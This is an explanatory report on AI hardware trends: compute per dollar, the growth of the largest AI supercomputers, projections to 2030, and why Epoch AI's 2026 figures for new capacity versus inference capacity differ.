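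So far, performance per dollar has improved at about the fastest pace forecast, which was 100-fold in 15 years. That pace would give a 2.3-fold improvement in two and three-quarter years, and the average performance per dollar of chips sold rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. It doubled every 2.9 years from the V100 to the B200, a pace that would raise it only 36-fold in 15 years.

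The disagreement over this step is mostly about how much compute it takes to match the brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough. If he is right, $25 an hour already rents ten times the peak speed required, and only the software is missing. The two views differ by a factor of at least 100,000. By comparison, doubling times of 1.7 and 2.5 years lead to improvements of 450-fold and 64-fold over 15 years, which differ by a factor of about seven. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged much of the uncertainty about the brain by giving an 80 percent chance that such an AI would need between a ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much compute as the brain.

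### The largest AI supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They included systems whose AI chips were on one campus and provided at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system at the time. They estimated that they had found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so they based their trends on the 57 systems that ranked in the top ten when they started up.

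| Property of the leading systems | Growth per year, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Speed per watt | 1.34-fold |

Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost shows that speed per dollar grew 1.32-fold a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. The costs include processors and network equipment as well as AI chips. Speed per chip grew faster than the 1.38-fold a year that Epoch AI had found for 16-bit chips in general, probably because the largest systems used the newest chips.

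Pilz and colleagues extended these trends from xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, run 20 million times as fast as a single H100, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

The next table compares their trend with what companies have built. The December 2026 row applies their growth rates to Colossus. H100-equivalents here are a system's peak speed divided by that of one H100. For Nvidia's recent chips, this ratio is nearly the same at 8-bit and 16-bit precision.

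| System | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.3 GW | $7 billion, hardware |
| Trend, June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0.6 GW | $14 billion, hardware |
| New Carlisle, about mid-2026 | 700,000 | – | 1.1 GW | $35 billion, all capital |
| Trend, December 2026 | 1.0 million | 460,000 | 1.0 GW | $22 billion, hardware |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.5 million | – | 1.2 GW | – |
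| Trend, June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion, hardware |

Amazon built the New Carlisle data centre for Anthropic. The power figure for Colossus 2 comes from Winer (2026), *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, and the figure for its computing capacity comes from Epoch AI's dashboard.

The largest data centres are therefore ahead of the trend, mainly because their owners spent more. Colossus 2 is ahead by about half. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $48.7 billion for the whole Colossus campus in September, with 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment. Pilz and colleagues estimate that buildings cost about $10 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting about $13 billion for buildings leaves roughly $36 billion for hardware, twice the trend's $18 billion for that month.

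According to Winer, Elon Musk said in early December that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days. That would take it to 2.5 gigawatts, a level the trend doesn't reach until spring 2028, though Musk has often missed his announced dates. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 2.7 million on the trend.

Going from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 20 million by June 2030 would take growth of about 2.1-fold a year, slower than in the past. The system might also need less than 9 gigawatts of power. Colossus 2 uses about 830 watts per H100-equivalent, and if speed per watt keeps improving 1.34-fold a year, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 6 gigawatts.

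Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main obstacle, because no industrial site used several gigawatts and 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They considered the chips easier to get, since 2 million would be 1 to 27 percent of the world production they projected for 2030. Companies could also split a training run between sites. In early 2025 nobody had publicly reported a data-centre campus above one gigawatt, and there are now at least two. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, building one takes about two years, so a company could start as late as 2028 on a site needed by mid-2030.

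Pilz and colleagues found that companies' largest systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so the size of the leading system does not set the size of the largest run. Training compute also grew faster than the systems did, because runs got 1.4 times longer each year. If that continued, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months, longer than is worthwhile when better chips and methods keep arriving. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need faster growth in hardware to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

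### Why the headlines of 2026 disagree

In late October 2026, Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reported growth of 2.5-fold a year. Three weeks later, Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reported almost twice that. All three work at Epoch AI and used its sales data, but Juniewicz and You measured new computing capacity, while Li measured inference capacity.

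| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Total compute of all chips sold, 8-bit | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Total compute from all major designers | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
| Total compute from Nvidia's chips | 2.3-fold | Since 2019 |

The 2.5-fold figure describes a flow, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter. To measure it, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of an H100. It chose 8 bits because developers now widely use that format to train and run models. The flow grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 went on sale in volume. In the November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown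 isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

A single supplier can move the quarterly total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of compute in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. It shipped only about 65 percent more chips, and the rest of the gain came from a switch to more powerful ones.

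The other figures describe the stock of compute, the total sold so far. A stock can grow faster than the annual additions to it. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled in 2025 while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. If the stock was 1 unit at the start of that year, companies added 2 units during it. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 5 units, the stock will grow from 3 units to 8, or 2.7-fold. If annual additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth would eventually settle at the same rate.

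The 4.6-fold rise should therefore be compared with the 2.6-fold rise in the stock of 8-bit compute. Epoch AI converts between the two by weighting each chip by how well it runs models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. Memory matters a lot here because agents work through long texts.

The two growth rates imply that the added chips could run 2.25 times as many agents per unit of 8-bit compute as the old ones. For each unit of compute in the old stock, buyers added 1.6 units, and for each unit of agent capacity they added 3.6, and 3.6 / 1.6 = 2.25. This gain can recur only if chips keep improving in the same way. If next year's chips were no better suited to agents than this year's, and the stock of compute grew 2.5-fold, agent capacity would grow only 2.9-fold.

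Capacity to run agents also depends on how fast each one has to work, because the same hardware can run far fewer fast agents than slow ones. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for a system with Nvidia's Rubin chips. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five, it produced about 800 tokens a second, or 161 for each user.

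### What hardware trends leave open

A hardware trend can forecast what a fixed amount of compute will cost. At October 2025 hardware rental prices, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million. Five years later, it would cost $175 million if compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or about $90 million if it doubles every 1.7 years. Even this forecast is weak over shorter periods. At the $3.28 an hour that one trading platform listed for an H100 in September 2026, the same run would have cost $1.3 billion.

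How much compute people will buy depends far more on their budgets. The table shows the growth in compute sold per year after five years.

| Doubling time of compute per dollar | Spending stays level | Spending grows 20% a year | Spending grows 56% a year, as in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 4-fold | 10-fold | 37-fold |
| 2.0 years | 5.7-fold | 14-fold | 52-fold |
| 1.7 years | 7.7-fold | 19-fold | 71-fold |

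The result changes by a factor of 1.9 down a column and by a factor of nine across a row. Forecasters have sometimes predicted spending well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with an earlier projection. That is growth of about 60 percent a year, but Epoch AI points out that much faster growth would require dramatic changes in the economy, because AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

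One developer's compute can still grow faster than the world's, because its share can increase. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A forecast for a single company therefore needs a third factor, the company's share of the world's compute, which cannot be derived from chip trends.

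Power and supply limit how much compute money can buy. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and speed per watt 1.34-fold, the power that new chips need grows 1.9-fold a year. At present, memory limits production more directly. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated future chip output from planned shipments of high-bandwidth memory because chipmakers are short of it, and warned that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use. Demand may also be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, as Epoch AI found for AI tokens in May 2026. If so, buyers would pay more for each unit of compute even while chips kept improving on schedule.
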